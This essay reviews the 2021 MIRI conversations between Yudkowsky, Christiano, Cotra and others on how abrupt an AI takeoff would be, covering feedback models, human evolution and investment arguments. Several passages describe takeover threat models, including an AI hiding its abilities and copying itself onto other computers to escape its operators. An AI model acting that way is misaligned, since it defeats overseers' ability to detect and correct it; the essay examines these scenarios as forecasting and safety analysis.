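# The 2021 MIRI conversations on AI takeoff, and whether multi-agent analysis matters

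## Who took part in the 2021 conversations and what they disputed

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published them between November 2021 and March 2022. The participants all worked on, wrote about or funded efforts to keep such an AI from killing everyone or permanently taking power from humanity. They disagreed about how hard that would be and how much warning the world would get. The longest argument was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky expected AI to jump from modest to overwhelming power, while Christiano expected several years in which AI would visibly remake the economy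 first.

### The participants and the logs

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, broadly shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. Most of the others worked outside MIRI. The introduction to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit he had founded that year, and Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded much of the field's work. Carl Shulman was at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Rohin Shah at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Richard Ngo had joined OpenAI by the time the logs were published. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, took part in some of the chats.

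MIRI set up private channels for the conversations on Discord, a chat service. Soares moderated the opening exchange, and he and Ngo kept running summaries in shared documents. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the logs with formatting help from Matthew Graves, according to Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*. His light edits corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages so that threads would read in order, and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited. MIRI called the transcripts "highly unedited and raw", and in them people talk past each other, get annoyed and stop for the night in the middle of an argument.

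| Dates of the chat (2021) | Main participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Sep. 5–12 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How hard it is to align a very capable AI |
| Sep. 14 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How AI capabilities grow |
| Sep. 14–15 | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" |
| Sep. 18–20 | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an AGI would think, and when it might turn on its makers |
| Sep. 20–21 | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | What each side's view predicts |
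| Sep. 21–22 | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extrapolating trends; AI's economic effects |
| Sep. 22–24 | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have small effects |
| Sep. 23–Oct. 2 | Nine people | Technology forecasting and gradualism |
| Sep. 25 | Ngo, with others | Ngo's own view of alignment |
| Oct. 4 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | What kind of thinking science requires |
| Oct. 19–Nov. 27 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; human intelligence |
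| Nov. 6–14 | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment might carry over to new situations less readily than capability |

Two written pieces accompany the chats. In one, a fictional dialogue, Yudkowsky attacks Cotra's method of forecasting when AGI will arrive, and in the other, Karnofsky replies. The series was published some time after the conversations took place. MIRI (2021) posted the "Takeoff Speeds" log on November 22, and the series closed with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) on March 2. This was all before ChatGPT. The participants kept citing OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and they disagreed about whether Codex, the coding model OpenAI had released in the summer of 2021, was useful yet.

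### The essay under dispute

The dispute goes back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts over whether an AI could improve itself so fast that one small project would take over the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson replied that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. MIRI later collected the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

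According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano took over Hanson's side of the argument, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano had made his case in "Takeoff Speeds", a February 2018 essay. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human power. Christiano held that the real disagreement was about the time before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI. He argued from two premises: a worse version of something is easier to build, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. Together they imply that weaker systems will already have transformed the world when the powerful one arrives. He thought history fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He considered opposing arguments based on the gap between chimpanzees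 and humans, the possibility of a missing key insight, and AI that improves itself, among others, and found none of them convincing. He made his claim checkable by tying it to how fast the world economy doubles. He also admitted that he did not feel he understood the opposing view, and asked for a better statement of it.

Yudkowsky responded to the essay three and a half years later, after Ngo asked him to. On the afternoon of September 14, 2021, he posted a scathing section-by-section response in the chat. Christiano joined that evening, and the two argued until after midnight.

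### The terms of the argument

A takeoff might begin with an AI that can do a competent programmer's job and end with one that can out-invent every laboratory on Earth. In a continuous takeoff, which the participants also called slow or soft, each very powerful system follows slightly weaker ones that already have large effects. Christiano gave the example of coding assistants that start out poor and improve gradually until they speed up programming a great deal, well before any catastrophe. In an abrupt takeoff, which they also called fast, hard or discontinuous, a system with decisive power follows systems that had little effect on the world. Yudkowsky pictured an economy growing by 5 percent a year until everyone dies within seconds.

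"Slow" is a misleading word for a continuous takeoff, which can still be fast. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply. Tom Davidson, whose forecasting model he was describing, expected about three years between AIs that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

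Christiano measured AI's effects by gross world product (world output), the total economic output of the world in a year. At the recent growth rate he quoted in the chat, 3 to 4 percent a year, world output doubles about every twenty years.

Recursive self-improvement, which the participants nicknamed "foom", is AI improving AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. An AI might halve the time needed to build its successor, and the successor might halve it again. Christiano focused on the crossover point, when AI contributes as much to AI progress as human researchers do. An example with invented numbers illustrates why he expected no overnight explosion there. If human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year, and AI contributes a quarter of a unit, doubling annually, the crossover comes after two years. The combined rate rises from 1.25 units a year to 2 over that time, then to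 3 a year later and 5 the year after that. This acceleration is steep, but people could watch it happen. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could graph such progress, and asked what would go on the vertical axis.

Yudkowsky focused on the first critical system, the first AI so capable that nobody could correct a failure of its alignment afterwards. An AI that could hide a copy of itself on stolen computers before its operators noticed anything wrong would qualify. He told Ngo that, in the best case, only a few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have it, and one of them would use it to destroy the world. Someone would therefore have to use that time to carry out a pivotal act, which means using a powerful AI to prevent anyone else from later destroying the world with AI. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that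 melt every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on. He meant this to show how much power the act would require, and said he actually had a different act in mind that was easier to align.

Much of the logs concerns single-system alignment, the problem of making one AI do what its developers or users intend. An example is getting a coding assistant to report that its program failed when it could hide the failure. Multi-agent analysis studies harms that arise from interactions among AIs, firms and states rather than from the goals of one system. For example, several companies might each hand their decisions to software because their rivals had done so, until no person could stop the whole system. This analysis is most obviously useful in a multipolar future, in which many AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and none dominates, such as one where a dozen firms each run AIs of about equal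 strength.

### Three questions that run together

The participants had trouble agreeing on what they were arguing about. Christiano wanted to bet on the next few years because Yudkowsky kept saying that events had embarrassed people with views like Christiano's. Yudkowsky answered that he did not know what concrete predictions followed from Christiano's view, and told him, "You think in a different language than I do." When Christiano talked about economic growth, Yudkowsky said that caring about GDP felt alien to him. He also expected regulation to keep useful AI from affecting the growth figures, so he would learn little if they stayed flat.

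In a preface to the opening log, Yudkowsky also asked readers not to report any of his arguments as the main one, because he had fitted each reply to the person he was answering, and different people get stuck on different points. Any tidy summary of either side's case is therefore a reconstruction from remarks made weeks apart and meant for different listeners.

Some of the confusion arises because participants in the logs often discuss three separate questions together: how abrupt the takeoff will be, how many systems or actors will hold decisive power at the end of it, and what safety researchers should work on.

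An answer about takeoff speed might seem to settle the rest of the dispute. If takeoff is abrupt, the project that crosses the threshold pulls ahead before its rivals can copy it, and by the time they react, its AI is strong enough to stop them. Steven Byrnes reasons in much this way in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a later defence of the abrupt view. He guesses that a future type of AI will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. From this he infers a sharp and local takeoff, probably with no deployment of the new type of AI beforehand, and an AI that could seize the world alone. If a single AI decides everything, the outcome depends on its goals, so researchers should work on single-system alignment rather than analyse a multi-agent world that won't exist.

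A continuous takeoff seems to support the opposite advice just as directly, since it gives many developers time to keep pace with one another. In *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023), Alexander described Davidson's model of a continuous but fast takeoff, in which people hand big parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability. In that world, the interactions among AIs, their owners and governments seem to be what researchers should study.

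Takeoff speed is a weaker guide to the number of powerful actors than it looks, and there were already reasons to doubt the link in 2008. In "Friendliness Factors", a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson listed fifteen influences on how far the best competitor in a field outstrips the rest. They include how easily information leaks, whether firms need inputs from one another, and how much quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted that these factors affect how much, and how soon, people need to worry about an AI's "friendliness", his word at the time for alignment. He added several of his own, including the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement, which ties dominance to the pace of takeoff. But leaks and shared suppliers could in principle keep several projects level through a very fast takeoff. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher,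 sketched such a case in his "Flash Economy" scenario, in which several AIs become superintelligent over a few months and divide the Earth among themselves. A slow takeoff could also leave one developer dominant, if its small lead compounds over years of steady progress.

Neither of the two main disputants based his research priorities on his views about speed. Christiano expected a continuous takeoff, and the centre he had founded worked on single-system alignment. Yudkowsky granted, for the sake of argument, that fairly crude AI might double world output over four years before anyone built advanced AI, but wrote that everyone would still die. Christiano did think speed mattered for strategy, because it determines whether people will have to act in a world already in upheaval from AI or in one that looks much like 2018 except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

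## Yudkowsky's case for an abrupt takeoff

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI will probably exist before an overwhelmingly powerful one. But he called it invalid to infer, as "Takeoff Speeds" does, that the slightly worse AI must have almost as large an effect on the world. He tried to explain why in much of what he told Christiano and Cotra over the next ten days. He pointed to several places where a small difference in design might produce an enormous difference in results, and he thought Christiano needed results to change smoothly in all of them.

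### Most of the technology, little of the impact

Yudkowsky argues that a precursor can contain 95 percent of a powerful AI's technology and have almost none of its impact. On his account, a small change in an AI's design can greatly increase its abilities, and a small increase in ability can greatly increase its effect on the world.

If an AI depends on twenty critical insights, an earlier system with nineteen of them may still be useless at the tasks that matter. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in playing strength. On LessWrong, a forum where the logs also appeared, one reader compared his view to a steam locomotive with a missing valve. People can push it at walking pace, and once someone fits the valve it accelerates to full speed, so it never cruises at 20 kilometres an hour. Another reader replied that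 real steam engines had a long run of feeble predecessors, the earliest of which pumped water, wasted most of their fuel and could not move their own weight. A third, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, agreed that the first AGI will look pathetic beside later ones, but said that how much damage it does will still depend on facts about computer science, just as the power of the first atomic bomb depended on facts about physics.

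Even a smooth rise in ability can have abrupt effects. Someone who has 95 percent of what it takes to build an artificial bacterium has nothing that reproduces, so they get far less than 95 percent of the impact. A self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations is almost useless on ordinary roads. Yudkowsky added that regulators hold back many useful inventions until a technology is powerful enough to get around them, and that an AI has no reason to act against its operators until it can hide completely.

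He asked for counterexamples from business, such as a company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. These examples are weaker than they seem, because in a winner-take-all market the runner-up can end up with nothing even when the two products are close. Christiano was also talking about whole industries, and later in the same response Yudkowsky admitted that these do sometimes earn money on the way to their crowning technology.

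Yudkowsky described a scenario to show how a precursor could fail to give warning. A laboratory uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs. It then has the next generation work on its own design, gets an exciting result and gives the system ten times the computing power. The new system becomes general, realizes it should hide its abilities, and builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. He warned readers not to treat this as his forecast. He wanted one coherent case in which the precursor had 95 percent of the code but far less than 95 percent of the effect, since one such case is enough to refute the inference from similar code to similar effect.

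He also objected to where Christiano had put the burden of proof. He thought the essay treated smooth change as the default, found a reason to set aside each exception, and returned to the default without having argued for it. Yet years of visible economic upheaval before the end require somebody to build an AI general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to improve itself, industry to adopt it quickly, and nobody to find anything better for several years. Yudkowsky asked what kind of AI that would be. His objection counts against a confident forecast of continuity, but it does not by itself make an abrupt takeoff likely. He drew his reasons for expecting a jump from feedback loops and human evolution.

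### The nuclear pile

Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that simple feedback loops don't work that way, and gave a nuclear pile as an example.

In a nuclear pile, each neutron can split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in this generation. Two piles that differ by only a few bricks can have k values of 0.999 and 1.001. If k is 0.999, a chain that starts with one neutron produces 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 neutrons on average before it dies out. If k is 1.001, each generation is 0.1% larger than the last, so after 10,000 generations there are 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, times as many neutrons as at the start, and the number is still growing.

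Yudkowsky had worked through the model in more detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), beginning with the first man-made chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago on December 2, 1942, with k at 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The level rose that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood the physics well enough to pull out the control rod in careful steps, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same with AI.

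For an AI, k stands for the return on cognitive reinvestment: how much further improvement the AI gets by putting each improvement to work on itself. Yudkowsky described three cases:

| Value of k | Why it might hold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Each further gain in performance costs exponentially more computing | Self-improvement peters out, and millions of geniuses achieve little more than one |
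| Slightly above 1 | AIs join a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year |
| Far above 1, with quick returns | An AI can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more computers, without waiting for new chip factories | One AI pulls far ahead of everything else |

He attributed the middle case, roughly, to Hanson. He also said the pile was only a simple process to start from, not an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He expected a large k because an AI could enlarge its own brain, speed it up and rewrite its basic algorithms. Humans have never been able to reinvest in their brains this way, even though farming, science and computers all brought compounding returns.

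A threshold at k = 1 does not by itself make a takeoff abrupt, because abruptness also depends on how fast k passes through it. The total length of a chain is 1/(1 − k), or 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. If a pile approaches the threshold slowly, its operators therefore get plenty of warning. Each time Fermi's team drew the rod out a little, the neutron level rose and settled at a higher value. Likewise, if researchers raise an AI's k in small steps, they should see AI contributing more and more to its own improvement before it can continue alone. But if a single discovery lifts k from 0.9 to 1.1, they will see very little beforehand.

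The length of a generation matters too. Ten thousand generations of prompt neutrons pass in less than a second. If each generation of AI took six months to build, a k of 1.001 would double its ability only once in about 350 years. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires k to cross 1 quickly, and also requires either that k end up well above 1 or that generations be very short. In the chat, he drew his evidence for speed from human history. Over the last 10,000 years, he said, people went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being just able to build AI. That is a very short time by evolutionary standards, and he thought the matching interval for AI might be a month or an hour.

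Christiano and Cotra made this disagreement fairly exact. For any AI, Christiano said, one can ask how long it would take to run away with no human help. He expected this time to fall steadily, and his natural guess was that it would halve each year. Everyone agreed that an AI able to run away in two hours would come after one able to do it in two years, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years after. At one halving a year, getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen years, so the slower AI would have run away long before the faster one existed.

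Yudkowsky doubted that the curve was smooth. He thought GPT-3 would never take off, even if it had about a billion times as long to think as later systems. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, though he suspected that the minimum threshold was not hard to reach. As Cotra summed it up, both men expected the time needed for takeoff to drop at some point from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expected that number to be small, while Christiano expected it to start large and then shrink.

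### Phase changes in continuous systems

A LessWrong commenter found this part of the logs frustrating because Christiano kept calling for continuous models and Yudkowsky for discrete events, as if one refuted the other. Continuous systems can still have phase changes. For example, water under steady heat warms to its boiling point, stays at that temperature while it turns to steam, and then warms again.

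The commenter proposed a simple equation for AI. Let Q be the quality of AI, A the speed at which humans improve it, and R the efficiency with which AI improves itself:

dQ/dt = A + RQ

While Q is small, human work dominates and Q grows almost linearly. Once RQ exceeds A, the AI's own contribution dominates and Q grows exponentially, even though the equation has no discontinuity.

Christiano replied that he usually thought about more elaborate versions of such models, and that not saying so was mostly a communication failure on his part. He argued that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it will be improving at about the same pace as when people did the work, because an AI that could do it much faster would have taken over sooner. He pointed out that this holds in the commenter's model. The rate of progress there grows as e^(Rt), so it doubles at the same interval before and after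 the changeover.

His own forecast was steeper. He expected the efficiency of AI to double about once a year while people did the work. Once AI did most of it, a doubling would take about six months, and later doublings would get shorter and shorter. If each took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into a single year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). The commenter was right that a smooth process can look like an explosion, but the equation did not show that the explosion would come without warning. Christiano granted that under other models AI might go quickly from much slower than humans to much faster, and he wanted Yudkowsky to supply one. He thought a fast takeoff was more likely to come from obstacles suddenly giving way than from any property of intelligence.

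Another LessWrong reader thought the pile was the wrong analogy. In a pile, the amount of uranium sets k, and the neutrons multiply without changing it, whereas the simplest models of self-improving AI have one quantity, intelligence, which produces more of itself. The reader suggested fire instead, which either has enough heat to keep going or does not. Later work on the feedback loop has continued to address the question Yudkowsky posed in 2013. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a toy model of the loop and frames the question mathematically in terms of returns to software research.

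### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can increase abruptly was the human species. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology, yet they are nowhere near able to travel to the Moon. Evolution shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but those brains can also design nuclear plants. Natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes after the human and chimpanzee lines split. He concluded that somewhere in the space of possible minds, a small change brings many new abilities at once.

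Christiano had answered this argument in his essay. He wrote that evolution steadily improves the traits it selects for, which are survival and reproduction, while other traits, such as usefulness, can change suddenly and unpredictably. AI developers will work directly on usefulness, so it should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky thought this dismissed the evidence without offering any other evidence in its place. In his view, developers may aim for something different from what natural selection favors, but the sudden gains in generality are still there to find. He allowed that modern training methods might approach those gains by another route, since a system like GPT-3 learns shallow patterns across a very wide range of subjects.

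On September 21 Cotra asked Yudkowsky how his view of takeoff would change if humans had surpassed chimpanzees mainly by having bigger brains. He said it would change a good deal. If evolution had steadily enlarged the same kind of brain and got predictable gains in return, he said, intelligence would be less frightening.

He then argued that brain size could not be the main explanation. Elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as human ones and no general intelligence. Cotra pointed out that they have fewer synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Yudkowsky replied that an elephant could then easily add synapses, because it already has a large head and would not face the deaths in childbirth that large heads cause in humans. Bigger brains would also have been a smaller relative burden for large dinosaurs than for any ape. Since neither lineage evolved in this way, he concluded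 that early humans must have had better algorithms, which made each extra synapse more useful.

Christiano thought the same argument would wrongly predict that primates have brains as efficient as those of birds. Birds get more intelligence than primates out of less energy, so small, efficient, clever brains are possible, yet evolution did not give them to primates. One therefore can't assume that evolution would have made every improvement that an animal's energy supply allowed. He also noted that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both birds and primates long before humans appeared. If there was a threshold at which bigger brains became worth the extra energy, it came well before the split with chimpanzees, which are already extraordinarily clever by animal standards. Primates reached human-level intelligence first, with birds close behind, but he thought elephants might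 well have reached it in tens of millions of years and dinosaurs in hundreds of millions.

He supported this with a rough calculation. Extending the relationship between brain size and intelligence among humans down to a chimpanzee-sized brain gives an intelligence about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. He thought this roughly matched the real gap between the species, after some allowance for culture. Yudkowsky called the comparison plainly wrong, because most people with an IQ of 40 have some brain damage and are not scaled-down versions of a healthy person. Neither of them had calculated how strongly evolution ought to have favoured intelligence. Yudkowsky had no such estimate available when Cotra asked for one, so the dinosaur argument rests on his sense of how useful extra intelligence would have been to dinosaurs.

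Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans, which was what she had asked about. He agreed, and said that his model did not require one in the same way. He still expected that many genetic changes had affected brain circuits while human brains were expanding, and he cited the prefrontal cortex, which had grown twice as fast as the rest of the brain. But he held this view less firmly than his view that early humans started out with better algorithms than dinosaurs.

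This concession considerably weakens the argument. The chimpanzee comparison seemed to show that one missing ingredient can separate a minor species from a dominant one. If the difference was mostly more of the same, the comparison shows only that steady growth in ability can have sudden effects. That still supports Yudkowsky, who began by distinguishing technology from its impact. He said that a critical part of the human jump came when people began to increase their own food supply and were no longer limited by what the savanna offered, which again resembles a nuclear pile going critical. But the comparison then gives no reason to expect a missing ingredient in AI, and a developer who enlarges and tunes current systems might reach the same point.

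They also disagreed about what an observer in the distant past could have predicted. Christiano thought the acceleration would have been clear 20,000 years ago, because brains had been changing rapidly for millions of years and culture for hundreds of thousands, and the pace was still rising. Yudkowsky imagined a sensible forecaster of the time saying that humans could eat only what their surroundings provided, and that their little handaxes were nothing compared to a liver or a wasp's sting.

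### The Wright Flyer

Two days later Cotra pressed the point, arguing that if Yudkowsky could accept that humans were largely scaled-up apes, he ought to be more open to AGI arriving through steady work on existing methods. He replied that she had confused the materials with the event. The aeroplane that the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk in 1903 used ordinary materials, not a new kind of steel that floated, yet it flew when earlier machines had not. The Wrights had built prototypes before it, he said, but those prototypes did not simply fly 80 percent slower.

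Historians can fit the Wright Flyer into a long-term trend in travel, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone alive at the time could have used such a trend to predict it. He expected AGI to arrive suddenly too, and people to fit it to a trend afterwards.

Cotra drew the opposite conclusion from the example. The first flight did almost nothing to the travel industry, which took many years and heavy investment to change. Christiano's view predicts steady progress in things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Hardly anyone was competing over how high a machine could fly, so a jump there is consistent with his view. By her account, his view implied that AI's Kitty Hawk moment had already passed. Early systems such as GPT-1 had shown that the method worked without changing anyone's life, and the years of improvement were under way.

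Bensinger, who was also in the chat, questioned how much aeroplanes and ships can teach us about the power of a first AGI. He argued that how weak a prototype is depends on the physics of the technology. A first aeroplane carries one person a short distance, but a first AGI might already be able to do scientific research. Cotra answered that people were using old technologies only to estimate how often a clever new idea produces a very large gain in a field where many people are already working hard, not to predict how powerful mature AI would be.

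I find her reading the more natural one for aeroplanes.

Aeroplanes needed airfields, passengers and decades of improvement before they mattered much. Yudkowsky's answer has to be that an AGI can improve itself and bypass the economy altogether, and he did say he had such a machine in mind. But this conclusion comes from the feedback model, and the Flyer adds little to it. The Flyer supports a more modest claim, that a new ability can appear suddenly after people have tried for years to achieve it.

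### Investors and secrets

Christiano expected continuity partly because people will be spending enormous sums on AI. If an approach promised huge profits, he reasoned, somebody would already have funded a smaller version of it. Yudkowsky replied with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses the word "secrets" for things people could find out but few yet know. Thiel argues that innovators have to believe such secrets exist, or they would have no reason to look for them.

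As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano's forecast requires that there be no secrets about AGI. Someone must spend $100 million on the approach that works before anyone else spends $1 billion on it. Many powerful actors must know which approach that is and what it is worth, and must have acted on that knowledge as early as they could. Yudkowsky had written fiction about such a world, dath ilan, where investors foresee the value of vaccines and have the factories ready before a pandemic begins, which did not happen on Earth with Covid-19.

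He drew the same conclusion from financial markets. In September 2021, prices were falling sharply around Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, although he had been reading about its troubles for several weeks. Far more people can trade shares than can build advanced AI, so if even traders react late, he saw no reason to expect AI investors to be early. Christiano noted that the wider market had fallen only 1.5 percent between Friday's close and Tuesday's open, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger swings close to Evergrande.

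Yudkowsky argued that important inventions often come from places where too little is invested for rivals' efforts to overlap. The Wright brothers, for example, spent very little compared with everyone working on travel. The first AGI might likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry. He expected it to come from a project deliberately aiming at AGI, whose research system would be well ahead of anything on sale.

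Christiano replied that large jumps become rarer as a field grows. A small team can leap ahead where few others are working, but in a crowded field others have already made the easy gains. A LessWrong reader objected that this depends on how the field is defined. Heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded in 1903, while flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group builds AGI with an unfamiliar technique, a defender of Christiano could always say afterwards that the technique was an uncrowded field of its own.

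Christiano answered with a claim that does not depend on the boundary. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. If the area matters, people notice the new approach and invest heavily in it before it overtakes the old one, so an observer can see it catching up. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. The reader accepted much of this but pointed out that it might give only a few years' notice, and that an AI could become dangerous in the laboratory well before it was good enough to sell. Yudkowsky still has a reasonable case that investors might miss the right path. But the exchange includes no estimate of how likely that is, and Christiano put only 10 to 20 percent on the more extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky described.

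### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might not come from a secret. In a follow-up on September 15, he wrote that the first workable path might extend an approach that had already made people rich and was now crowded with competitors. He could even imagine, with a little more difficulty, that it lay where the competition for profit was most intense. That seemed to him unlike most of the history of technology, though he admitted that historians may simply prefer the more interesting cases. Even then, one company could hold a lead, as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC did in semiconductors. He still expected sudden and fatal behaviour in such a world, but he did not argue for this in the follow-up.

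Yudkowsky also made concessions about the early stages of AI. He found it very plausible that the first general AI would be weaker than a human, and he could not rule out that some shallower system would have huge effects before it. He thought there might be a period of three months or two years with strange, half-brilliant systems. When Christiano and Cotra described AI speeding up the whole process of making chips, he said this would be a much more material part of a runaway loop than he usually pictured.

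In his broadest concession, Yudkowsky told Christiano, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days." He was more confident about what very powerful minds would do than about the turbulent years leading up to them. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

This modesty makes his view hard to refute, since it allows almost anything to happen before the end. Christiano thought it also meant Yudkowsky could not claim that events had been proving him correct. If the two expected the same things until shortly before the end, nothing that had happened so far could favour either view. Cotra added that Yudkowsky was less agnostic than he sounded, because he was more confident than Christiano that powerful AGI would come soon, and that belief should affect some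 of what he expected of the next few years.

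## Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

Much of Yudkowsky's reply concerned precursors that contain most of a powerful AI's technology but have little of its effect. Christiano told him that he had no strong view about how much technology the two systems would share, and that his claim was about what they could do. He said that whatever the decisive AI does, earlier systems will have been able to do practically the same thing, only more slowly or less well. He argued that if the final system can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done it first.

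### Why someone would build the weaker system

"Takeoff Speeds" supports this claim with an argument about money. Suppose a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much and training an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. Someone who wanted military power could likewise have spent less, sooner, and used a smaller advantage to take the company's assets. The same reasoning applies to the weaker system, so the argument implies a series of cheaper and weaker AIs going back in time, each worth building when it first became possible.

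The series breaks if at some point half the money buys almost nothing. Yudkowsky thought this would happen because of the thresholds he expected. He added that any AI able to transform the world quickly, despite bureaucratic resistance, could also run away if its makers let it think for longer. Sensible makers, he argued, would hold it back until they could use it to prevent the world from ending. This is a good reason to doubt that years of profit will come first, but it is a weaker objection to the series itself. If the weaker system can already run away, it is the decisive one, and Christiano can ask what came before it.

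He reasoned about generality in the same way. If the ability to learn anything is as valuable as Yudkowsky believes, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it, so it will appear early, in systems that are otherwise poor. In 2018 Christiano suspected that researchers could already build an AI that would learn without limit given enough time, and that nobody did so because it would be uselessly slow. Yudkowsky granted that the first general AI might be weak, but pointed out that its makers could then give it a hundred times as much computing power, and that nothing in the essay shows why the next stage should take five years. He was right, because the argument about money gives only the order in which systems arrive, and Christiano needed another argument to show how far apart they would be.

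### The crossover argument

Christiano expected that when AI first overtook human researchers at improving AI, it would be improving itself about as fast as they had been improving it. He argued that an AI that doubled its own abilities every ten seconds could not be the first to outpace them, because a much slower one would have done so long before.

Christiano compared this to the point at which human culture began to change faster than human genes. He said nobody should have predicted that culture would be infinitely fast when it overtook evolution, because it would overtake evolution as soon as it was as fast. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and doubted that he could translate the phrase "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms.

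In his rough timetable, where doublings take 12 months under human researchers and then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, AI's first *n* doublings take 12 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months:

| Doublings since AI took over | Length of the latest doubling | Time since AI took over | AI's output, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 | 3 months | 9 months | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 10.5 months | 8 times |
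| 5 | 11 days | 11.6 months | 32 times |
| 10 | 9 hours | just under 12 months | 1,024 times |

Half of those ten doublings happen in the last 11 days. The early ones provide warning, but a government that needed six months to respond to an eightfold gain would be too late. Taken literally, the series also reaches infinity at the end of the year, so physical limits would have to interrupt it before then.

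Christiano expected events to move somewhat more slowly than this timetable, which assumes that people and AIs are perfect substitutes, each able to do all of the research alone. The most extreme takeoff he found plausible was the version of it in which earlier AIs had also left the physical economy unchanged, which he called unlikely but coherent. He thought it more likely that people and AIs working together would outperform AIs alone for some time. In that case, AI would speed up the whole field well before it could run the field. He expected that at some point an AI would make people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress.

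Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program that helped lay out a chip would fulfil this "prophecy", and whether one slow journal editor could stop it from ever being fulfilled. Christiano said that he meant the output of the entire field, with whatever bottlenecks it has in practice. Cotra added that regulators have little say over much of the relevant work, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. That weakens Yudkowsky's point about bureaucracy, at least for this part of the economy.

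Christiano's argument depends on people using AI in AI research as soon as it helps. He said that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to do this, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day changed their minds. If a laboratory kept a capable system out of its own research for two years and then started using it there, progress would jump even if every underlying ability had grown smoothly.

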